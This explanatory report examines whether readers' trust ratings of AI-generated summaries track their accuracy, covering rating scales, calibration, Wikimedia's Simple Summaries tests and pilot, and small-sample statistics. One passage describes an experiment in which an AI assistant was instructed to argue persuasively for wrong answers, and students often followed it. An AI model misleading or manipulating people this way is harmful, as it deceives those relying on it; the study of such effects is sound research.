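# Does Trust in AI-Generated Summaries Track Their Accuracy?

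## What trust ratings and accuracy checks measure

An AI-generated summary is a shortened version of one or more documents, written by a computer program. The program is now usually a large language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People see these summaries above search results, in news apps, beside research papers and in medical record systems. The companies and researchers who make or test them often ask readers to rate how much they trust what they have just read, typically on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7.

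Whether average trust ratings track the accuracy of summaries matters largely because ratings are easier to collect than accuracy checks. A reader can rate a summary in a few seconds. To check its accuracy, someone has to read the source, compare the two texts and judge every discrepancy, and if the source is a clinical record or a scientific review, that person needs expert training. Ratings are therefore much more common than accuracy checks, and people may be tempted to present a high average rating as evidence that the summaries are accurate.

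The substitution would do less harm if readers checked a summary before rating it, but many people do not check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on language model output without verifying it. It also cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified the output. Both figures cover all kinds of AI output, so the rate for summaries may differ.

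### How researchers collect ratings

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask a single question. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), Do, Ostrand and colleagues showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about which films Beyoncé had appeared in, with the relevant Wikipedia paragraph beside it. Participants rated their trust in the AI system that had produced the answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Separate questions asked how accurate the answer seemed and how easy it was to check. A single trust question suits studies that measure trust repeatedly during a task, because a long questionnaire interrupts the work (*Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, 2024), but the rating doesn't show why a person gave it.

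Do and colleagues wrote an answer and deliberately made about half of it wrong. When they added reference numbers that linked its statements to sentences in the source, average trust rose from 2.63 to 3.40, although the wording, and therefore the accuracy, had not changed. The rating for ease of checking fell from 4.29 to 3.81. It may be reasonable to think better of a system that displays its sources, but the increase in trust is not evidence that this answer was accurate. Some of the increase may also be due to the order of the versions, since every participant saw the plain one first.

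Many studies measure trust with several statements instead of one question. Participants rate their agreement with each, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers average the ratings. According to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), researchers can ask, at a minimum, whether a person trusts the machine's outputs and whether the person would follow its advice. ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), the public trial registry entry for a University of Galway experiment on plain-language summaries of health research, has a longer list. Its five statements cover trust in the information, the reliability of the source, confidence in the accuracy of the information, the expertise of the source, and willingness to use the summary for health decisions. Only one is directly about accuracy, so a reader who assumes that a respectable institution stands behind the text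 can agree with most of the list without forming any view of whether the text is true.

Other scales are less closely tied to the text. The second of two experiments in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) measured trust with four statements, two of which, "I trust AI tools" and "AI tools are trustworthy", concern AI tools in general. Researchers defend such scales with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. Alpha was 0.80 here, but a scale could score very well on it and have no relation to accuracy. In the first experiment, which used a shorter scale, trust scores correlated so strongly with scores for habitual dependence on AI (0.70) that the two scales failed the usual test for measuring different things.

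Commercial products more often have a button under the summary, with a thumbs-up or the question "Was this useful?". A click records satisfaction, and only from people who choose to respond. Developers also collect pairwise preferences, where a person sees two versions side by side and picks the better one. This avoids the problem that some people give higher ratings than others, but it only compares the two summaries, and the preferred one may still be inaccurate. Do and colleagues asked participants to rank three versions of the Beyoncé answer. Participants ranked the one with reference numbers highest (1.21 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.62 for the plain version), even though they had found it harder to check.

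In the remaining format, people state a probability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and had them rate their confidence in each of their answers on a slider from 0% to 100%. Unlike ratings on an agreement scale, these percentages can be compared directly with the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. The researchers deliberately picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so this figure overstates everyday overconfidence.

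### Trust, trustworthiness, satisfaction and reliance

Most later work builds on Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but leave it off because switching it on takes too long.

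Four things need separate names. *Stated trust* is the attitude people report, usually on a rating scale. *Trustworthiness* is how dependably the system produces accurate summaries, regardless of how anyone feels about it. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as making a decision based on a summary without opening the source. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how people judge research summaries, separates these three in the same way. A *satisfaction rating* is a judgement that a summary was useful, clear or pleasant to use, which a person can make without checking anything.

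Satisfaction did not track accuracy in an experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. Ninety people chose between pairs of cars for an imaginary delivery business, looking for the larger ratio of cargo space to length. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. Users of the AI tool finished faster and reported a more satisfying experience, and when its information was reliable they chose about as well as the others. The last pair included a car whose cargo space the tool tended to misreport, because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down. Its users relied too heavily on the wrong number, but a satisfaction survey at the end would still have favoured the AI tool.

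High usability scores can also accompany high trust. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing scientific literature that required them to stop at checkpoints, and they rated its usability well. When asked about trusting its summaries without additional checking, they gave a neutral average rating of 3.02 out of 5, but 22 of them (35%) answered 4 or 5. Those who expected to save more time tended to trust more, though the correlation was modest (0.30) and may only reflect a general liking for AI.

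People also sometimes rely on a source they say they don't trust. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, which concerned advice rather than summaries, an AI assistant was instructed to argue for the wrong answer in each of four conversations with a student. The student saw the correct answer after every conversation. In a fifth conversation, the assistant disagreed with the student again, and students followed its advice 61% of the time, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The contrast is weaker than these figures suggest, because students gave the rating after seeing the fifth correct answer, and the fifth question was the one they had felt least sure about. In another experiment, where the last question was one that participants had answered correctly and with confidence, they followed an equally unhelpful assistant only 21% of the time. This suggests that people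 are more likely to follow a source they distrust when they are unsure of their own answer.

Trust and reliance also seem to diverge in universities. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described low trust in AI systems but high reliance on them. They described high trust in teaching staff, whose knowledge they respected, but relied on them little because social barriers kept them from asking questions. Usage figures for a summariser are therefore no better a substitute for stated trust than stated trust is for accuracy.

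Designers want *appropriate reliance*, which means people accept the output when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured this through behaviour, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show it. A person may trust a system highly because it agrees with what they already think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants worked with an AI that sometimes misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, participants who reported more trust performed worse.

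### How researchers establish accuracy

The *accuracy* of a summary means how closely it matches the content of its source, without false additions, distortions or misleading omissions. A summary that faithfully reproduces a mistaken article is accurate in this sense, even though it misinforms its readers. Do and colleagues treat faithfulness to the source and factual correctness as the same thing, but only because they assume that the source is reliable.

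In a claim-by-claim check, the checker splits the summary into separate statements, looks for the relevant passage in the source for each one, and records whether the source supports it, contradicts it or does not address it. This does not reveal what the summary has left out, so the checker also has to list the main points of the source, preferably before reading the summary, and see which are missing. An accuracy figure means little until the reader knows whether the researchers counted accurate statements or error-free summaries. If each of ten summaries contains ten statements, one of them wrong, 90% of the statements are accurate but none of the summaries is free of error.

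Suppose a paper reports a trial in 120 adults under 50. A drug reduced back pain after four weeks, the benefit had gone by week twelve, and five participants developed a rash. A summary of it could go wrong in these ways:

| Error | Example | What a reader can notice without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "After four weeks the drug had made pain worse." | Only a clash with another sentence of the summary or with the reader's own knowledge |
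| Fabrication | "Participants also slept better." | Only an invention that is implausible on its face |
| Omission | No mention of week twelve or of the rash | Almost nothing, because the gap leaves no mark in the text |
| Overgeneralisation | "The drug relieves back pain." | That the claim lacks limits of age or time, but not whether the source had set any |

Researchers classify errors in summaries differently depending on their purpose. The ISRCTN entry for the Galway trial lists incorrect, irrelevant, omitted and outdated information, and puts fabrication under a separate heading for safety. Outdated information is an awkward category because even a faithful summary of an old review can contain it, and an assessor needs knowledge from outside the source to notice it.

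Readers can spot some errors. The Beyoncé answer described *Austin Powers in Goldmember*, a comedy, as a documentary and named one of its characters as a co-star, which anyone who knows the film would recognise as wrong. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 58% of the people who had personally come across false AI output said they had recognised it mainly by the poor quality of the content. That sample of errors is biased because respondents could not report errors they had missed, such as a wrong dose in a fluent sentence that did not look like poor content.

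Readers can overrate an answer's accuracy even with the source in front of them. Of the 104 participants, 17 rated the half-wrong Beyoncé answer 5 or more out of 7 for accuracy, although the Wikipedia paragraph was beside it. Some aids to checking make the problem worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who judged AI answers with the help of an AI-written explanation trusted the AI more, accepted more of its answers and were worse at detecting its errors than people who had only the source document. One possible reason given in the paper is that participants who found themselves accepting most answers took their own agreement as evidence that the AI was usually right.

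For these reasons researchers who want a firm measure of accuracy turn to experts, and then have to show that the experts agree. The Galway plan calls for two specialists in systematic reviews, who independently grade each summary from 1 (errors that mislead) to 3 (no errors), while a third specialist settles disagreements. It also sets a minimum for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts what chance alone would produce:

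κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The discount for chance agreement matters when errors are rare. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of statements as accurate. If they did so at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91% of statements, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5, which is below the 0.7 that the Galway plan requires.

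Agreement also depends on the type of error. When two members of Jones and colleagues' team coded conversations for persuasive tactics and falsehoods, their kappa was between 0.48 and 0.86 for every category except statements that were misleading without being false, where it was 0.36. If that carries over to summaries, even careful judges will disagree most about misleading emphasis and omission, and a study that counts only outright falsehoods will look more precise but miss these errors.

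### Calibration and discrimination

Lee and See held that trust should match what a system can do. They pictured this as a graph with the automation's capability on one axis and trust on the other. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above it and leads people to misuse a system. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Distrust lies below the diagonal and leads people to leave good equipment unused, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers.

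Trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong in particular cases. Besides this average match, Lee and See described *resolution*, how much differences in capability are reflected in differences in trust, and *specificity*, how much trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. Someone who trusts a summariser "fairly well" may be right about it in general but not know that it handles news reports well and laboratory results badly.

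Trust in individual summaries has two measurable properties. *Calibration* is how closely people's confidence matches the share of summaries that are correct. If a well-calibrated reader gives each of a set of summaries a 70% chance of being correct, about 70% of them will be. *Discrimination*, which is closely related to resolution, means trusting correct summaries more than incorrect ones, whatever the overall level of trust.

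Take ten summaries, of which seven are correct, and two readers who state how likely each one is to be correct.

| | Each of the 7 correct summaries | Each of the 3 incorrect summaries | Average stated probability | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Reader B | 90% | 60% | 81% | 70% | 11 points |

Reader A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because A gives correct and incorrect summaries the same number. Reader B's average is (7 × 90 + 3 × 60) / 10 = 81%, which is 11 points too high, but B ranks the summaries perfectly. In all 21 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect summary, B gives the correct one the higher number.

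Which reader is better off depends on how they use their ratings. If each has time to check only three summaries against their sources, B will pick the three with the lowest ratings and find all three errors, while A has to choose at random and will find, on average, fewer than one. But if neither checks anything and both act on every summary they think is more likely right than wrong, B does no better than A, because B rated even the wrong summaries at 60% and so relies on all ten, as A does. B's average also doesn't show that B was 10 points too cautious about the correct summaries and 60 points too confident about the wrong ones.

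### Why 4 out of 5 is not a probability of 80%

A trust rating records how strongly a reader agrees with a sentence such as "I trust the information provided in this summary". That sentence contains no frequency, so a score of 4 out of 5 should not be read as 80%. Two readers who both believe that a summary has an 80% chance of being right can reasonably give it different ratings. One who wants the gist of a news story might tick 5, while one who is deciding about a medicine might tick 2. A lesser problem is that 4 is three quarters of the way up a scale that runs from 1 to 5, so even the arithmetic behind 80% is doubtful.

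The planning figures for the Galway trial show why a trust score can't be compared directly with an accuracy rate. For summaries written by people, the researchers assumed an accuracy rate of 80% and expected an average trust score of 4.5 out of 5. These figures aren't enough to determine whether the researchers expected readers to trust the summaries too much, too little or about the right amount.

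A trust rating can be a percentage without being an estimate of accuracy. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey reported trusting ChatGPT "100%" when an error would not matter and "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. ChatGPT's reliability does not depend on what the user has at stake, so these percentages must express something closer to willingness to rely on it. Another participant lost trust during the survey after seeing an example of false output, and was alarmed at having had many texts summarised in the past, although the accuracy of those summaries had not changed. To measure calibration, researchers have to ask for the probability that a particular output is correct and say what counts as correct. The psychologist Mark Steyvers and colleagues did this when they found that people overestimate the accuracy of AI answers.

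Most rating scales can, however, test discrimination, meaning whether readers trust accurate summaries more than inaccurate ones, because this requires only the order of the ratings. If readers give accurate summaries an average of 4.1 and inaccurate ones 3.2, their trust follows accuracy to some extent. Ahmed and colleagues made this kind of comparison for hospital discharge instructions with and without deliberate errors. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) shows the limits of such a result. Trust can be slightly higher for a perfect system than for a nearly perfect one and still be too low for both.

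Both tests require outputs whose quality is known and varies. About 40% of the papers in that review compared what people believed about a system with what it could do, most often by deliberately varying its reliability. In one experiment, different participants worked with systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In another, the researchers lowered reliability in steps from 100% to 0% and checked whether trust ratings fell too. If every summary in a study is correct, or nobody has established which ones are wrong, the ratings give an average level of trust but there are no known differences in accuracy to compare it with.

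## Wikipedia's test of AI summaries on eight readers

In October 2024 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, showed eight people an AI-generated summary and asked whether they would trust it. Its staff concluded that the participants' trust was "appropriate", but they did not report checking whether the summary was accurate. By June 2025 the summary feature was close to a public pilot, which the Foundation paused after Wikipedia's volunteer editors objected. Outsiders can follow most of these events because the staff log their tasks on Phabricator, a public tracker, and the editors hold their debates in public.

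### One summary and thirteen questions

The Foundation's staff thought that many Wikipedia articles were too long to take in quickly and too hard for the average adult. They proposed "Simple Summaries", short plain-language versions that the language model Aya would write and that readers could open from a closed box near the top of an article. The hypothesis recorded in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Article Summaries* was that the test would help determine whether summaries could increase reader retention, judged from clicks and patterns of use, and it did not cover accuracy.

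Eight people tried a prototype on their own while Userlytics, a remote testing service, recorded their sessions. The prototype contained only one summary, of the introduction to the English Wikipedia article on dopamine. The staff also wanted to know whether people understood the feature and could use it, according to the project page, which survives in a partly French version as MediaWiki's *Lecture/Web/Expériences de découverte de contenu/Résumés d'articles simples*.

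Most of the 13 questions in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Setup and run Userlytics test of article summarization* (2024) were about the interface. Participants had to find the summary box, guess what it did, click on it and explain whether it had behaved as they expected. One question asked what they thought was meant by "Unverified", the label for summaries that no editor had checked. Only the tenth question asked about trust: "Would you trust the information presented in the Simple Summary?" Participants answered in their own words and gave reasons, rather than using a rating scale. No question asked them to compare the summary with the article. Two asked what information was missing, but one came before participants had opened the box, and the other was about the whole page.

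The staff member who reported the results on Phabricator wrote that participants found the feature easy to use and useful, and that they had "an appropriate level of trust in the machine-generated summary". The project page described the same finding as "a high level of trust". A researcher can observe high trust by listening to people, but calling it appropriate, in Lee and See's sense, also requires knowing how good the system is. The staff member may have meant only that participants sounded neither gullible nor dismissive, but that attitude would still have been too trusting if the summary was poor.

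According to the fuller write-up of the test, some participants trusted the summary more because a machine had produced it. The "unverified" label, meant as a caution, also seemed to raise trust, perhaps because participants took it as a sign of honesty. Correct and incorrect summaries alike would have been machine-written and labeled "unverified", so neither cue could help a reader tell a good summary from a bad one.

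The team later asked for more research, explaining that the first round had not provided much context for "some participants' critical reaction". Neither of the two short accounts of the results gives the number of participants who said they would trust the summary.

### Checking the summary against the article

An editor who signs as CMD posted the first published check of the dopamine summary in June 2025 on Wikipedia's *Village pump (technical)*, a discussion page for editors. CMD compared the five sentences in the project's screenshot with the article and found that the article fully supported only the first, which called dopamine a neurotransmitter. The second listed emotion among the brain functions that involve dopamine, but the word appeared in the article only in the titles of a couple of references. The fourth said dopamine helps people focus, which the article did not mention.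 The fifth gave depression as a leading example of a related disorder, but the article mentioned depression only once, in passing.

CMD's most serious objection was to the claim, in the third sentence, that dopamine creates a sense of pleasure. The article describes this as a popular belief and contrasts it with the current view in pharmacology, that dopamine makes things seem worth pursuing ("motivational salience"). The summary therefore presented as fact a misconception that the article corrects. Readers who already held the misconception would probably have found the summary more convincing because of this error.

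"One sentence in five" is a harsh score for the summary. CMD rejected the second sentence because of one word, and counting individual claims would have given a higher share of supported statements. No one else rated the summary. The article may also have changed between 2024, when the summary was written, and the check in 2025. None of this justifies the sentence about pleasure, so the summary contained an error by any method of counting.

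If the eight participants saw the text in the screenshot, as editors in the discussion assumed, their trust may have been high, but it was not appropriate. They could also have noticed the problem, because the prototype showed the top of the article on the same page. CMD remarked that some of the flaws would be obvious to anyone who read the introduction. The test could have shown whether ordinary readers noticed them, but nobody asked the participants about the flaws.

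### The browser trial

Because the reactions were favourable, the team went on to test summaries in a Chrome browser extension that people had to install themselves. Between 4 and 17 December 2024, users of the extension viewed pages with a summary 10,198 times and opened the summary 825 times (8.09%), according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyze summarization experiment* (2024). The team asked "Was this useful?" under the summary and received 101 answers, of which 76 (75.2%) were "yes".

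These answers are satisfaction ratings, counted by click rather than by person. The product manager, ovasileva (2024), wrote in *Deploy summary experiment* that the extension sent a signal each time someone opened a summary or pressed a button. One user who opened ten summaries could therefore account for ten of the 76.

The Foundation checked the quality of its summaries but did not publish an accuracy rate. During 2024 a researcher judged fewer than 100 outputs by eye and found them promising, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Building a model for content simplification (Q2)* (2024). The researcher also tried standard automated scores but distrusted them, because cutting the original text short could score surprisingly well. The team then generated summaries for about 8,000 popular or important articles. These passed a "legal and quality review", yet the staff wrote in Wikimedia Phabricator's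 *Simple summary experiment* (2024) that their quality was "sometimes spotty". The staff planned to replace them using a newer model and a better prompt, but put the replacement on hold on 5 December and later dropped it. The summaries that earned 75.2% approval therefore seem to be ones that the team had wanted to replace.

By March 2025 the researcher had five automated checks, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify, select, and implement relevant quality metrics for evaluation*. They covered readability, grammar, tone, correct language, and "meaning conservation", which estimates how far the original article supports the summary. Meaning conservation is the closest of the five to accuracy, but like a claim-by-claim check, it is not designed to detect omissions, and its score is a model's estimate. The researcher's examples of problems in the first round concern tone. For instance,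 a summary of the article on São Paulo used the phrases "awesome museums" and "super tall buildings". The scores for individual prompts and languages went into spreadsheets that only the Foundation's staff can open.

### The comparison of good and bad summaries

In early 2025 the Foundation began a study that came much closer to testing whether trust follows quality. The team wanted to know how summaries of varying quality might affect Wikipedia's reputation. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Simple summaries on Mobile and Desktop Web*, the Foundation's researchers warned that another round like the first would not directly show how bad summaries affect readers. They designed an experiment instead.

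Participants from an external panel had an equal chance of seeing good summaries, bad summaries or none. Each person saw one easy and one hard article, in varying order, and answered questions about their trust in Wikipedia before and after reading. If trust had fallen among people who saw bad summaries and held steady among the others, that would have been evidence that readers respond to quality. It would have been indirect evidence, because the repeated questions were about Wikipedia and not the summaries. It would also matter what made the bad summaries bad, since a childish tone is easier to notice than a false statement in good prose.

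The researcher in charge sent the team a nearly complete report through an internal link and left open whether to create a public page for the project. The Wikimedia Foundation does not appear to have published the results. Its research report for the first half of 2025 lists the work on evaluating summaries but not this experiment, and acknowledges that some of the researchers' work for other teams has no public output. The experiment might have shown whether trust follows accuracy, which the two tests with public results could not.

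### The pilot and its pause

The team planned a two-week pilot on Wikipedia's mobile site for June 2025, in which a small percentage of readers could opt in to the summaries. The pilot would succeed if readers opened summaries more than 4% of the time and the feature did not harm the length of visits, the number of pages viewed or the use of links between articles. It could have met all of these conditions even if the summaries were false.

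It is unclear which summaries the pilot would have used. The MediaWiki page refers to those already "evaluated in the browser extension experiment", though that evaluation consisted of counting openings and yes-or-no clicks. But in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Regenerate articles summaries with new prompt, model & filters*, staff treated a new set as "needed for launch". The old summaries were admittedly uneven in quality, but if the pilot had used new ones, the 76 favourable clicks would have been about different summaries.

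Editors learned of the plan at the start of June and rejected it almost unanimously. Many of their reasons had little to do with accuracy. Every article already opens with an editor-written summary, volunteers did not want more text to maintain, and some opposed any AI-written text on Wikipedia. Editors also objected to the evidence. One called a test of a flawed summary on eight people laughably insufficient, and pointed out that thumbs-up buttons record whether people liked an answer, not whether they had checked it. On 4 June the product manager announced that the Foundation would pause the launch. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* attributed the pause to an "overwhelmingly negative reaction".

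Some editors defended the pilot. One found it troubling that the community would not tolerate a two-week experiment, since projects learn by experimenting. Another argued that showing summaries thousands of times would be a significant test. That is a fair reply to the complaint about eight participants, but it does not address accuracy. Ten thousand views would have precisely measured how often readers open summaries, but not how often the summaries were wrong.

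### What seven out of eight would show

Suppose seven of the eight participants had said they would trust the summary. That is 87.5%, but another eight people might easily have given a different figure. A *95% confidence interval* shows how far the result could be from the percentage among all users. If researchers repeated a test many times with new random samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true percentage.

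The best-known formula takes the observed share and adds and subtracts a margin. For seven out of eight it gives 65% to 110%, and for eight out of eight it gives 100% to 100%, as if eight people could settle the matter. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids both absurdities. It takes each possible true percentage in turn, asks whether the observed result would be surprising if that percentage were correct, and keeps the ones for which it would not. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of people and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

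[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For *p* = 0.875 and *n* = 8, this is 0.75 ± 0.22.

| Result | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 participants | 87.5% | 53% to 98% |
| 8 of 8 participants | 100% | 68% to 100% |
| 76 of 101 answers | 75.2% | 66% to 83% |

Seven of the eight answers were favourable, but with so few answers, the true share of users who trust the feature could be anywhere from just over half to almost all. The browser trial gives a narrower interval because it had more answers.

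The true uncertainty is larger than the table shows, because the calculation assumes that the respondents are a random sample of users and that each answer is independent. People who install an experimental browser extension are not typical readers, and several clicks may have come from one person. The interval also covers only the share of people who would answer favourably. Asking a million people about the dopamine summary would have given the Foundation that share almost exactly, but the summary's sentence about pleasure would still have been wrong.

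### Why small tests overstate quality

Several mechanisms bias the results of small product tests upwards, so readers can't correct for the error just by remembering the wide interval. Random variation alone would make a system look too bad as often as too good.

A test with few summaries can miss rare errors. If a system gets one summary in ten wrong, a test with a single summary, like the one on Userlytics, has a 90% chance of containing no error. With *n* summaries chosen at random, the chance is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>.

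| Summaries in the test | Chance of seeing no error if 10% are wrong | Chance of seeing no error if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 55% |

The number of participants doesn't affect these figures, because eight people who read the same summary still see only one. For Wikipedia, the concern was scale. If 2% of 8,000 summaries had errors, 160 would be faulty, yet a test of 30 would more likely than not find none. The medical studies discussed later also have small document samples, and in those a single wrong dose can matter more than many correct sentences.

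A small test can make a system seem more accurate than it is, because the usual result is a clean one and people take it as reassurance. Small samples do not underestimate the error rate on average, since one test in ten would happen to pick a faulty summary and make the system look far worse than it is. In the editors' discussion, for example, one editor reported giving the dopamine article to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, and finding no invented content in the paragraph it produced. Others replied that one good output does not show that the next will be good. A third editor asked Gemini to summarise the article on Genghis Khan, which that editor had written, and counted two inaccuracies in 162 words.

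The test did not reveal the error in the dopamine case. Such a test can reveal an error only if a faulty summary is in the sample and a participant recognises the fault and mentions it. If each of the eight participants has a 10% chance of doing both, there is a 43% chance that none will. If one does, the analyst may record one sceptic and seven satisfied users, although only the sceptic's answer is informative about accuracy.

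Organisations usually develop the ideas that test well in pilots and abandon the rest. This is sensible, but it also makes the results of the surviving pilots too flattering. According to MediaWiki's *Reading/Web/Content Discovery Experiments*, the Foundation's team ran four experiments in the second half of 2024 and intended to use the results to choose which features to build.

Suppose that 60% of all users would approve of a feature, and that the feature goes ahead only if at least seven of eight testers approve. The chance of exactly seven approvals is 8 × 0.6⁷ × 0.4, or 9.0%, and the chance of eight is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, so about 11% of such pilots pass. The pilots that pass have an average approval of 89%, because each scored either 87.5% or 100%. Anyone who sees only those pilots will overestimate approval by 29 percentage points, even if every tester answered honestly and the results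 were reported accurately.

The effect grows with the number of ideas tested and shrinks with the number of testers. If a team tests four features of this quality on eight people each, the chance that at least one passes is 36%. With 100 testers, a feature that 60% of users like would almost never reach 87.5%. A second test on new people removes the bias if readers rely only on its result. The browser trial was such a test, but it asked about usefulness instead of trust, so its result cannot be compared directly with that of the Userlytics test. There is no evidence that the Foundation applied a cut-off like this one, or that the summaries passed by luck. The calculation shows only that a pilot's favourable results deserve less weight if the decision to go ahead depended on them.

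Respondents also select themselves. In the browser trial, 825 openings produced 101 answers, a response rate of 12%. The favourable share of all openings could be anywhere from 9% (76 of 825), if all 724 unanswered openings were disappointing, to 97% (800 of 825), if all of them were useful. If half were useful, it would be 53%. The Wilson interval of 66% to 83% does not account for this, because it measures sampling error among people who answer, not the difference between them and everyone else. Collecting more answers at the same response rate would narrow the interval but leave the range of 9% to 97% almost unchanged.

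Non-response does not always inflate approval, since annoyed people sometimes answer more readily than contented ones. But in a trial like this one, people who dislike AI-written text would probably not have reached the question, because participants first had to install the extension, accept its terms and choose to open a summary. They opened one on only one page view in twelve.

The editors who stopped the pilot were self-selected as well. One of them warned that comments on discussion pages always give a skewed picture, and another estimated that only one in 500 registered editors ever posts on the village pump pages. The second editor also recalled a survey from about ten years earlier that drew some 500 responses through an outside survey service and two on Wikipedia. A third editor countered that a discussion with 85 participants was reasonably representative of the people who would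 have to correct the summaries. That argument is persuasive about whether volunteers would do the work, but less so about whether readers would like the feature. Unlike the readers' and editors' opinions, CMD's check does not depend on whether CMD is typical, because anyone can repeat it by opening the article.

The Foundation tried to avoid self-selection by showing a survey about the summaries to randomly chosen editors, but one editor found the link in the site's code, posted it and encouraged others to fill in the survey many times. Several editors also noticed that the favourable and unfavourable ends of the scale swapped on the last page, and two said this had nearly made them give the opposite of their real opinion.

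The last mechanism is politeness, as test participants often guess what the researchers hope to hear. Nicola Dell and colleagues measured this effect in *Yours is Better!* (2012) by interviewing 450 people in Bangalore. When participants believed that the interviewer had developed one of two identical pieces of technology, they were about two and a half times as likely to prefer it. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, they were about five times as likely to prefer it. Participants still tended to prefer the interviewer's version after the researchers made it visibly worse.

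Wikipedia's eight participants probably felt much less pressure to be polite. They worked alone, with no interviewer to please, and they were asked which aspect of the feature had confused them, which made criticism easy. But they knew they were testing a new feature and that someone would evaluate their answers. They also saw no competing version, so it was natural to call a tidy paragraph on a familiar website "trustworthy" and "useful". The December trial was a better test in this respect, because politeness is less likely to influence an anonymous click in a browser.

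### What eight people can find out

The Userlytics test was a reasonable way to look for interface problems, which was one of its purposes. Usability specialists such as Jakob Nielsen have long recommended tests with about five people because common problems appear almost at once. If a flaw affects a third of users, the chance that at least one of eight participants runs into it is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or 96%, compared with 87% for five participants. A test with eight people is much less useful for finding rare problems, since a flaw that affects one user in twenty has only a 34% chance of appearing.

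Such a test does not need a representative sample, because even one participant getting stuck reveals a possible problem, and the recording often shows why. In the eight sessions, participants could not easily tell the summary from the article while the box was closed, and the staff concluded that they had to fix this before release. The write-up also noted that the sample was small, and the team went on to gather more data and commission the comparison of good and bad summaries. Much of the criticism from editors overlooked this and treated an early design exercise as if the Foundation had offered it as proof.

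The defence does not extend to the finding about trust. Participants know whether a box confused them, but they cannot know whether a paragraph about neurochemistry matches its source unless they compare the two. And while one person's confusion is enough to show that a design can confuse, one person's trust does not show that a summary deserves it.

The Wikimedia Foundation's later *Reader Foundational Research Oct 2025* (2025) used a small sample and a large one to learn different things. Eight people recorded themselves whenever they visited Wikipedia over ten days, and these diaries could show in detail how a visit unfolds. A separate survey collected 2,843 responses about what readers were looking for, which could give a rough idea of how common each purpose is.

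Larger experiments on simplified text are also feasible. *LLM-based Lossless Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension* (Guidroz, Ardila et al., 2025) reported a randomised study with 4,563 participants and 31 texts from six subject areas. Even without a larger study, the Foundation could have learned more about trust from its eight sessions. It could have pointed participants to the summary's sentence about pleasure, asked them to find the matching passage in the introduction, and then asked again whether they trusted the summary.

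## Readers given summaries with deliberate errors

Ahmed and colleagues planted errors in AI-generated versions of hospital discharge instructions and asked readers how much they trusted the text. Unlike the Wikimedia Foundation's staff, the researchers knew which readers had seen a faulty summary. Readers trusted the correct versions more in both experiments, but in the second the average difference was only a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, and it disappeared among people who depended on AI somewhat more than average.

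### Five discharge texts, correct or altered

The researchers picked five sets of instructions at random from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised hospital records, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write versions of them. The correct versions kept the clinical content of the original. The incorrect versions had deliberate changes to critical medical details, in three places in experiment 1 and six in experiment 2. The original instructions always appeared beside the AI version, so anyone who compared the two line by line could have found every error.

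The survey software randomly assigned each participant one text. Some participants saw key passages in bold, which the researchers hoped would make them evaluate the text more carefully. In experiment 2, the bold passages covered all six places where the incorrect texts differed from the original.

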